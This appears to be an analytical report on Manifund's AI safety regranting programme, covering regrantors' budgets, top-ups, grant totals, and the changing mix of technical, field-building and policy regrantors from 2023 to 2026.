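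Nanda, Becker and Kidd gave 51% of the money, although their listed budgets made up 37% of the total in January 2026. Much of Nanda's and Becker's lead comes from one project each. Forethought received 45% of what Nanda gave, and Lyptus Research received 43% of what Becker gave.

Kidd's giving was much more spread out, with 38 grants averaging about $5,600. Many paid for travel or a few weeks of work. Together, he and Chen made nearly half of the cycle's grants but directed less than a sixth of the money. Ngo and Perez each put at least four-fifths of their total into a single $100,000 grant.

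Manifund presented the 2025 programme as a way to make fast grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Nearly three-fifths of the grants were in that range, and most of the others were smaller. But the six grants above $50,000 made up a third of the money. Some of the smaller grants were parts of a larger commitment. In April 2025, for example, Nanda made two grants, of $30,000 and $20,000, to a project on philanthropic advising.

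It is unclear why Thiergart and Besiroglu made no grants. They may have been too busy or found nothing they wanted to fund, or Manifund may have listed their budgets without paying the money into their accounts.

### How three regrantors exceeded their listed budgets

Top-ups and leftover money explain the extra spending by Nanda, Becker and Kidd.

| Regrantor | Left from earlier rounds | Paid in during the cycle | Given by June 2026 | Left at the end |
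|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda | $133,000 | $377,000 | $449,000 | $61,000 |
| Becker | $200 | $350,000 | $350,000 | $1,200 |
| Kidd | $83,000 | $175,000 | $213,000 | $46,000 |

Nanda's total here includes a $1,500 research workshop grant that is missing from Manifund's dashboard. The amounts Becker and Kidd had left at the end include small donations from other users.

The January 2026 list seems to have counted the main payments for 2025 and ignored leftover money. Its figures include some top-ups to the starting budgets. Nanda's $350,000 was $250,000 at the start plus $100,000 in the summer of 2025. Becker's $200,000 began as $100,000, and Manifund added $50,000 twice that autumn.

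Leech's figure also dates from after he had started making grants. In June 2025 Manifund's page for him showed $89,500 left after $10,500 in grants, so he had started with $100,000. He had also offered Apart Research $4,500, which left him $85,000. In August he gave $97,000 to a feature film about people gradually losing control to AI, so Manifund must have topped up his budget by then.

Manifund topped up some regrantors who were running low and at least one who wasn't. Kidd had about $11,000 left when he received another $50,000 in spring 2026, and he received $25,000 more soon afterwards. Nanda still had about $216,000 when he received $100,000 in the summer of 2025, and he received another $27,000 around the end of the year. Without these payments, he couldn't have given Forethought the full $200,000 in February.

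Becker's last top-up seems to have been meant for one project, Lyptus. Manifund's page for him shows payments of $100,000 and $50,000 in about April 2026, next to grants to Lyptus of $99,980 and $50,000. He had only about $200 before the money arrived. Most likely, Becker told Manifund that he wanted to fund Lyptus, and Manifund found the money. If so, Manifund had more say over this grant than over one from an ordinary budget, because it could have declined to provide the money.

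Outside donations made almost no difference to these totals. Other users gave Kidd $1,000 and Becker $1,200 during the cycle. Nanda received $29,000 from two other accounts later in 2026, too late to be included.

### Did smaller payments prevent another rush?

Regrantors did not rush to spend their budgets at the end of the 2025 cycle. They gave about $100,000 in May and June 2026 combined, compared with $370,000 in February, when five of them funded Forethought. They gave about $210,000 in December 2025, more than in October or November, but December is a common time to donate and some organisations were raising money then.

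This could be because Manifund had started letting at least some regrantors keep unspent money and giving out part of the year's funds as top-ups. Both changes reduce the need to overbook. When a regrantor who makes few grants has $100,000 instead of $400,000, less money goes unspent, and Manifund can give the rest to a regrantor who is spending theirs.

Top-ups can also encourage regrantors who want a larger budget to spend too quickly. The 2025 record shows little of this. Hobbhahn's account received $100,000 in 2025, and he still had about $17,000 a year later. In December 2025, Abramovitch spent the rest of his balance on research into isolating AI models' knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. He made the grant after a 45-minute call with the researcher and hoped to give more later.

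According to Manifund's dashboard, regrantors spent $2.0 million of the cycle's $2.1 million budget, or about 95%. This probably overstates the share of available money they used. The payments on the account pages, the other listed budgets and the amount Chen gave add up to about $2.1 million, so the dashboard's budget figure probably leaves out money from earlier rounds. Including what Nanda and Kidd had left from those rounds, regrantors had about $2.3 million and gave about 85% of it. More than half of the rest was in the budgets listed for Thiergart and Besiroglu.

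### What the $5.1 million includes

The July 2026 copy of the dashboard shows 331 grants to 201 projects by 22 regrantors. The average grant was about $15,000, and the average project received about $25,000 from regrantors.

The dashboard counts each payment as a separate grant, so one project supported by four regrantors counts as four grants, and instalments from the same regrantor are also counted separately. The 146 grants of the 2025 cycle went to 88 projects. In its 2023 review, Manifund reported 54 grants but was counting funded projects, so the two totals aren't comparable.

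The dollar total excludes what other donors gave to the same projects. In the 2025 cycle, for example, Lightcone raised $238,000 through Manifund, of which $135,000 came from regrantors.

At least two grants are missing from the 2025 list: Nanda's workshop grant and $5,000 from Abramovitch for a study of the cost-effectiveness of AI safety videos and other content. Together they come to $6,500, too little to change the rounded totals. The dashboard includes no explanation of how it treats investments, such as the $40,000 for Lantern Bioworks, or grants that recipients later return.

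Some of the money may not have paid for any work yet. Manifund counts a grant as deployed when it goes to a project, but the recipient still has to withdraw and spend it. Manifund's 2023 programmes sent $2.06 million to projects, and users had withdrawn $1.62 million by the time of the review. Abramovitch, for example, gave $15,000 towards research on steering AI models with signals from a brain-computer interface. Months later the money was still in the recipient's account because the project hadn't raised the minimum it needed to start.

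## How did the mix of technical researchers, field-builders and policy people change?

Technical researchers held about 80% of Manifund's regranting money in 2023 and 44% in January 2026. Their share of the regrantors fell much less, from six of 16 to four of 13. Their share of the money fell mostly because the five $400,000 budgets ended, all of which had been held by people from technical AI safety. Policy and strategy people went from holding none of the money to 19%, but they gave nothing to policy projects in the 2025 cycle.

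### Sorting the regrantors

These figures count each regrantor once for each year they received a budget, by their main job at the time. Heads of organisations are classified by their organisation's main work. Technical research means studying or testing AI models. Policy and strategy means working out how governments, companies or society should handle advanced AI, including forecasting. Anyone who doesn't fit technical research, policy and strategy, or field-building is under "other". An asterisk marks a doubtful case.

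| Main job | 2023 | January 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Hubinger, Hume, Aschenbrenner, Hendrycks\*, Gleave\*, Suzman\* | Nanda, Perez, Becker\*, Hobbhahn\* |
| Field-building | Kidd, Araujo\* | Kidd, Bates, Mangla\* |
| Policy and strategy | None | Larsen, Ngo\*, Thiergart\* |
| Other | Abramovitch, Chen, Weinberg, Freeman, Sempere, Becker\*, Kleinwaks\*, Mowshowitz\* | Abramovitch, Besiroglu\*, Leech\* |

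This comparison leaves out Qualy, whose job isn't public. It also leaves out the 2024 round, because the few regrantors known from it were mostly identified through grants that Manifund later wrote about, which probably favours people with large budgets.

Hendrycks, Gleave and Hobbhahn are researchers who also run research organisations. Suzman's role at ARC Evals is unknown. Becker is in two groups because his employer in 2023 is unknown, but by 2025 he was on METR's technical staff.

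Ngo's profile on Manifund's site calls him an "AI safety and governance researcher", which fits two groups equally well. Thiergart's work on protecting AI systems from hackers is partly engineering, but she counts as policy and strategy mainly because in her previous job she led research for MIRI's technical governance team. Besiroglu would fit better under strategy if he had still been at Epoch, but he had moved to Mechanize, which doesn't work on safety. Leech's consultancy takes on many kinds of research. Mangla was at Constellation when Manifund announced her budget, but by December 2025 she worked for the AI Futures Project, a job that would put her under policy and strategy.

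Uncertainty about how to classify the other 2023 regrantors matters less because their budgets were small. Araujo managed research at Rethink Priorities and helped start projects, Kleinwaks worked on policy and biosecurity, and Mowshowitz writes about AI policy among many other topics.

### People and budgets

| Main job | People, 2023 | Budget, 2023 | People, January 2026 | Budget, January 2026 |
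|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 6 of 16 | 80% | 4 of 13 | 44% |
| Field-building | 2 of 16 | 4% | 3 of 13 | 17% |
| Policy and strategy | 0 of 16 | 0% | 3 of 13 | 19% |
| Other | 8 of 16 | 16% | 3 of 13 | 20% |

The 2023 percentages are based on assumed budgets of $400,000 for each large regrantor and $50,000 for each small one. Manifund had less money than these budgets add up to, but splitting its two actual pools equally among their members gives the same results to within a percentage point. The large pool held 78% of the money.

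In 2023 the average technical researcher had nearly seven times the budget of the average regrantor from the other groups. By January 2026 the average technical researcher had less than twice as much, about $194,000 compared with $108,000. If every regrantor had received the same amount in both years, technical researchers' share of the total budget would have fallen from 38% to 31%.

By headcount, the "other" group changed most, falling from half of the cohort to under a quarter. In 2023 it included both members of Manifund's staff, a probable student, a forecaster and a fund manager. The 2025 cohort had fewer people from outside AI safety, so it was less varied in that respect. Chen made grants in the 2025 cycle without being on the list, and counting him would make the "other" group four of 14.

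The mix shifted towards field-building after the programme opened. Mangla was the only field-builder among the first ten regrantors Manifund announced in spring 2025, and two more, Kidd and Bates, appeared on the list later. Bates's budget is larger in Longterm Wiki's March 2026 copy of the list, which raises field-building's share to 18% and changes no other group's share by more than a percentage point.

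The shares of money given differ from the shares of budgets. In the 2025 cycle, technical researchers gave 50% of the money, field-builders 21%, and policy and strategy people 11%. The policy and strategy share is low partly because Thiergart made no grants.

### Recoding the doubtful cases

The table below shows the share of technical researchers under three classification rules. The strict rule excludes every doubtful case. The broad rule adds Becker to the 2023 technical group, and Ngo, Thiergart, Besiroglu and Leech to the 2026 group.

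| Rule | Budget, 2023 | Budget, January 2026 | People, 2023 | People, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 47% | 27% | 3 of 16 | 2 of 13 |
| Main coding | 80% | 44% | 6 of 16 | 4 of 13 |
| Broad | 82% | 71% | 7 of 16 | 8 of 13 |

The technical share of the budgets fell under all three rules, though by only 11 points under the broad one. The fall in the number of technical people is much less certain, because the broad rule shows a rise instead. These figures don't support a confident claim that Manifund replaced researchers with other kinds of people.

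The strict rule leaves only employees of AI companies: Hubinger, Hume and Aschenbrenner in 2023, and Nanda and Perez in 2026. They had nearly half of the budgets in 2023 and still had more than a quarter in January 2026.

The share of policy and strategy people rose under both a strict and a generous count, but the rise could be small. If only Larsen counts, the share rose from zero to 6%. If a generous count includes Araujo, Kleinwaks and Mowshowitz in 2023, and adds Mangla in 2026, it rose from 6% to 24%.

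The rise in field-building's share of the budgets depends on how Hendrycks and Gleave are classified. If running an organisation counts as field-building, including them raises the group's share of the 2023 budgets to 35%. Hobbhahn would also have to be included for consistency, which makes the share 23% in January 2026, so it would have fallen.

### Did technical people fund technical work?

In its review of 2023, Manifund counted $1.57 million for 27 projects in technical AI safety, an average of about $58,000 each, and $112,000 for ten in AI governance, an average of about $11,000. The categories overlap, and the totals include some money from people who weren't regrantors. Technical work got about three-quarters of everything Manifund sent to projects that year, close to the technical researchers' share of regrantors' budgets. Aschenbrenner's $400,000 for the projects that Perez was mentoring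 made up a quarter of the technical total.

Individual grants also matched regrantors' jobs, as with Hubinger's technical grants and Kleinwaks's biosecurity project. Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*, an update from summer 2023, includes Hume's reasons for supporting Apollo Research. He worked on interpretability at Anthropic, and two people at Apollo had published work that contributed to Anthropic's research on dictionary learning, a way of picking out separate concepts inside a model. He also thought a group outside a large company could study Apollo's subjects without much computing power.

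In the same update, Araujo explained how he had judged a project without a technical background. He matched a $5,000 donation to a series of AI safety hackathons because he had helped run an earlier one and thought it was good at finding talent. He wanted someone more technical to assess the participants' work, but he didn't think the work was the main point of the project.

Abramovitch is the clearest exception. He ran a cryptocurrency fund but backed technical work by Timaeus, Apollo, Joseph Bloom and Thiergart. He relied partly on other people's expertise. Nanda had recommended Bloom, and Abramovitch cited favourable feedback from outside reviewers on Thiergart's project.

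By the 2024 round, some technical researchers were funding policy and media. Gleave's $100,000 for SaferAI and Hendrycks's $250,000 for the publication AI Frontiers together came to more than three times what all governance projects had received in 2023. Gleave's reasons for funding SaferAI had little to do with his own research. He told Richardson that it was one of very few policy groups to have made headway in the European Union, and the only one he could think of in France. SaferAI also couldn't accept money from Open Philanthropy.

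### Where each group's money went in the 2025 cycle

Regrantors' jobs were much less closely linked to the subjects of their grants in the 2025 cycle. Manifund's dashboard doesn't sort that year's grants by subject, so the amounts below come from a rough sorting by project title and description, and are rounded to the nearest $5,000.

| Regrantor's main job | Technical research and tools | Strategy and policy | Everything else |
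|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | $375,000 | $305,000 | $310,000 |
| Field-building | $115,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Policy and strategy | $40,000 | $0 | $180,000 |
| Other, including Chen | $80,000 | $5,000 | $270,000 |

"Everything else" includes training, journalism, films and the forum LessWrong. It also includes $80,000 for work on acausal interactions, in which agents that have no contact affect one another's decisions by reasoning about each other.

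Technical researchers gave 38% of their money to technical work, the largest share of any group, compared with 27% for field-builders. But a few large grants affect these shares more than the regrantors' jobs do. Without Becker's $150,000 for Lyptus Research, the technical researchers' share would fall to the field-builders' level. If Nanda and Perez hadn't funded Forethought, it would have been 54%.

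Forethought, which researches how the world should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, received $365,000, nearly 90% of all the money for strategy and policy. Nanda gave $200,000 of this and Perez gave $100,000. Nanda had invited Forethought to apply, and he valued its high-level thinking about what people should be doing. Perez gave because Forethought had suggested research areas that he and some of his collaborators hadn't considered, so his job influenced the grant even though the money went to strategy.

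The strategy and policy people spent their budgets on work outside those fields. Larsen gave $40,000 to a technical project on world models, which are AI systems' internal pictures of their surroundings, and another $40,000 to the acausal work. Ngo gave $100,000 to Apart Research because he thought getting people to run experiments was probably the best kind of AI safety outreach.

Strategy and policy got 21% of the cycle's money if Forethought is included, and about $43,000, or 2%, if it is not. Governance got about 5% of Manifund's money in 2023, so whether policy funding grew depends on whether Forethought's research on long-term strategy counts as policy. Kidd, a field-builder, gave about three-quarters of the $43,000, including about $12,000 for the AI governance exchange focused on China and $10,000 for a campaign to build support for an AI treaty between the US and China.

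Technical research and tools got about 30% of the cycle's money on this strict count, down from three-quarters in 2023. Including the acausal work, training for technical researchers and Becker's grants to AI Digest raises the share to about half. This broader count may be the fairer comparison with 2023, because Manifund's categories for that year were broad and overlapping.

### What predicted a grant better than a job title

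Small grants followed regrantors' jobs more closely than large ones did. About half of Nanda's 22 grants were for technical research or tools, many of them in interpretability, his own field, but they made up only about a quarter of the money he granted. Most of the rest went to Forethought, philanthropic advising and a $60,000 grant to a fellowship for people who want to blog about AI. He explained that the fellowship had fallen into a gap between existing funders, so its lack of money wasn't a sign that others had considered and rejected it.

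Hobbhahn's grants have a similar pattern. Eight of his ten were technical, and many were close to Apollo's work on testing models. His largest was the $25,000 for Lightcone Infrastructure, though he noted that he had meant to fund individuals researching scheming instead.

A researcher can judge a $10,000 technical project from their own knowledge, and often hears about it through work. There may be few technical projects that need $100,000 from a regrantor, since established research groups can apply to larger funders. Regrantors with a lot of money left would then look to organisations they know by reputation, which are less likely to be in their own field. This is a guess, but it fits Nanda's and Perez's grants.

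Becker's large grants fit his job better. He gave $72,000 to AI Digest, which makes interactive demonstrations of what AI can do. He was interested in its AI Village as a way to test AI systems outside the neat tasks of ordinary benchmarks, though most readers would see the grant as communications work. Sorting grants by subject can therefore miss links that the regrantor's explanation makes obvious.

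Past jobs and personal interests also mattered, so some grants are hard to predict from the categories used here. Leech used to produce Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, and his biggest grant was $97,000 for a feature film by someone who had also worked with Patel. Abramovitch's profile mentions his concern for animal welfare, and he gave $20,000 to a project on making AI systems care about nonhumans.

### Why the budgets became less technical

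D's choices explain most of the initial mix. All five regrantors D nominated were technical, compared with at most two of the eleven small regrantors, Suzman and possibly Becker. By January 2026, D's five were no longer on the list.

One of the 11 regrantors Manifund chose itself in 2023 was a technical researcher, compared with four of the 13 in the 2025 cohort. The apparent move away from technical researchers was therefore mostly due to the loss of D's group, and Manifund itself may have come to favor them more. It isn't known who picked each of the 2025 regrantors, so the later mix may partly reflect donors' preferences.

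Manifund's wish to cover more subjects probably also contributed to the change. Its 2025 announcement gave model testing, interpretability, AI policy and field-building as examples of the coverage it wanted, and the first ten regrantors included at least one person for each. But two of the four subjects are technical, so this criterion was as much a reason to choose a variety of researchers as to choose fewer of them. Manifund published the criterion together with the names, so it may partly describe choices Manifund had already made.

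In 2023 a LessWrong reader had already asked for wider coverage, requesting a regrantor from organisations that study cooperation between AI systems. The reader admitted that this would help their own project, and Manifund asked for names. Nobody from the organisations the reader mentioned is on the January 2026 list. The end of the $400,000 budgets had a more certain effect, because it would have cut the technical share sharply even if the regrantors had stayed the same.

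Former grant recipients who became regrantors don't explain much of the shift. Perez, Hobbhahn, Besiroglu, Thiergart and Leech had a third of the January 2026 budgets between them. The two technical researchers in this group had 39% of its money, close to the 44% that technical researchers had across the whole list. Most of the 2023 money had gone to technical work, so recruiting recipients should, if anything, have kept the cohort technical.

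Part of the change came from people changing jobs. Thiergart's 2023 project, on steering AI models, was technical, but she now counts as policy and strategy. Becker moved from the "other" group to the technical group with a $200,000 budget. If he had still counted as "other" in January 2026, technical researchers' share of the budgets would have been 11 points lower, at 33%.

### A different kind of policy person

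In its 2026 list of possible regrantors, Manifund said that many of its past grants had leaned towards technical safety and that it wanted to include more people who think about policy and advocacy. It named five such people: Oscar Delaney of Macroscopic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, Michael Trazzi, Dave Kasten of Palisade, and Araujo, the only one of them who had been a regrantor before.

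Calvin and Trazzi are closer to practical politics than Larsen, Ngo or Thiergart. Calvin has helped pass state laws on AI safety, and Trazzi organises protests against the race to build more powerful AI. The 2025 cohort had nobody whose main job was to change laws or organise campaigns.

Policy people's share of the budgets would hardly change. If all 34 people on the list got $50,000, these five would have 15% of the money, or 21% counting Larsen and Ngo, who are also on the list. The share in January 2026 was 19%. Any increase in policy funding would therefore have to come from what the new regrantors chose to support, within Manifund's limits on political grants.
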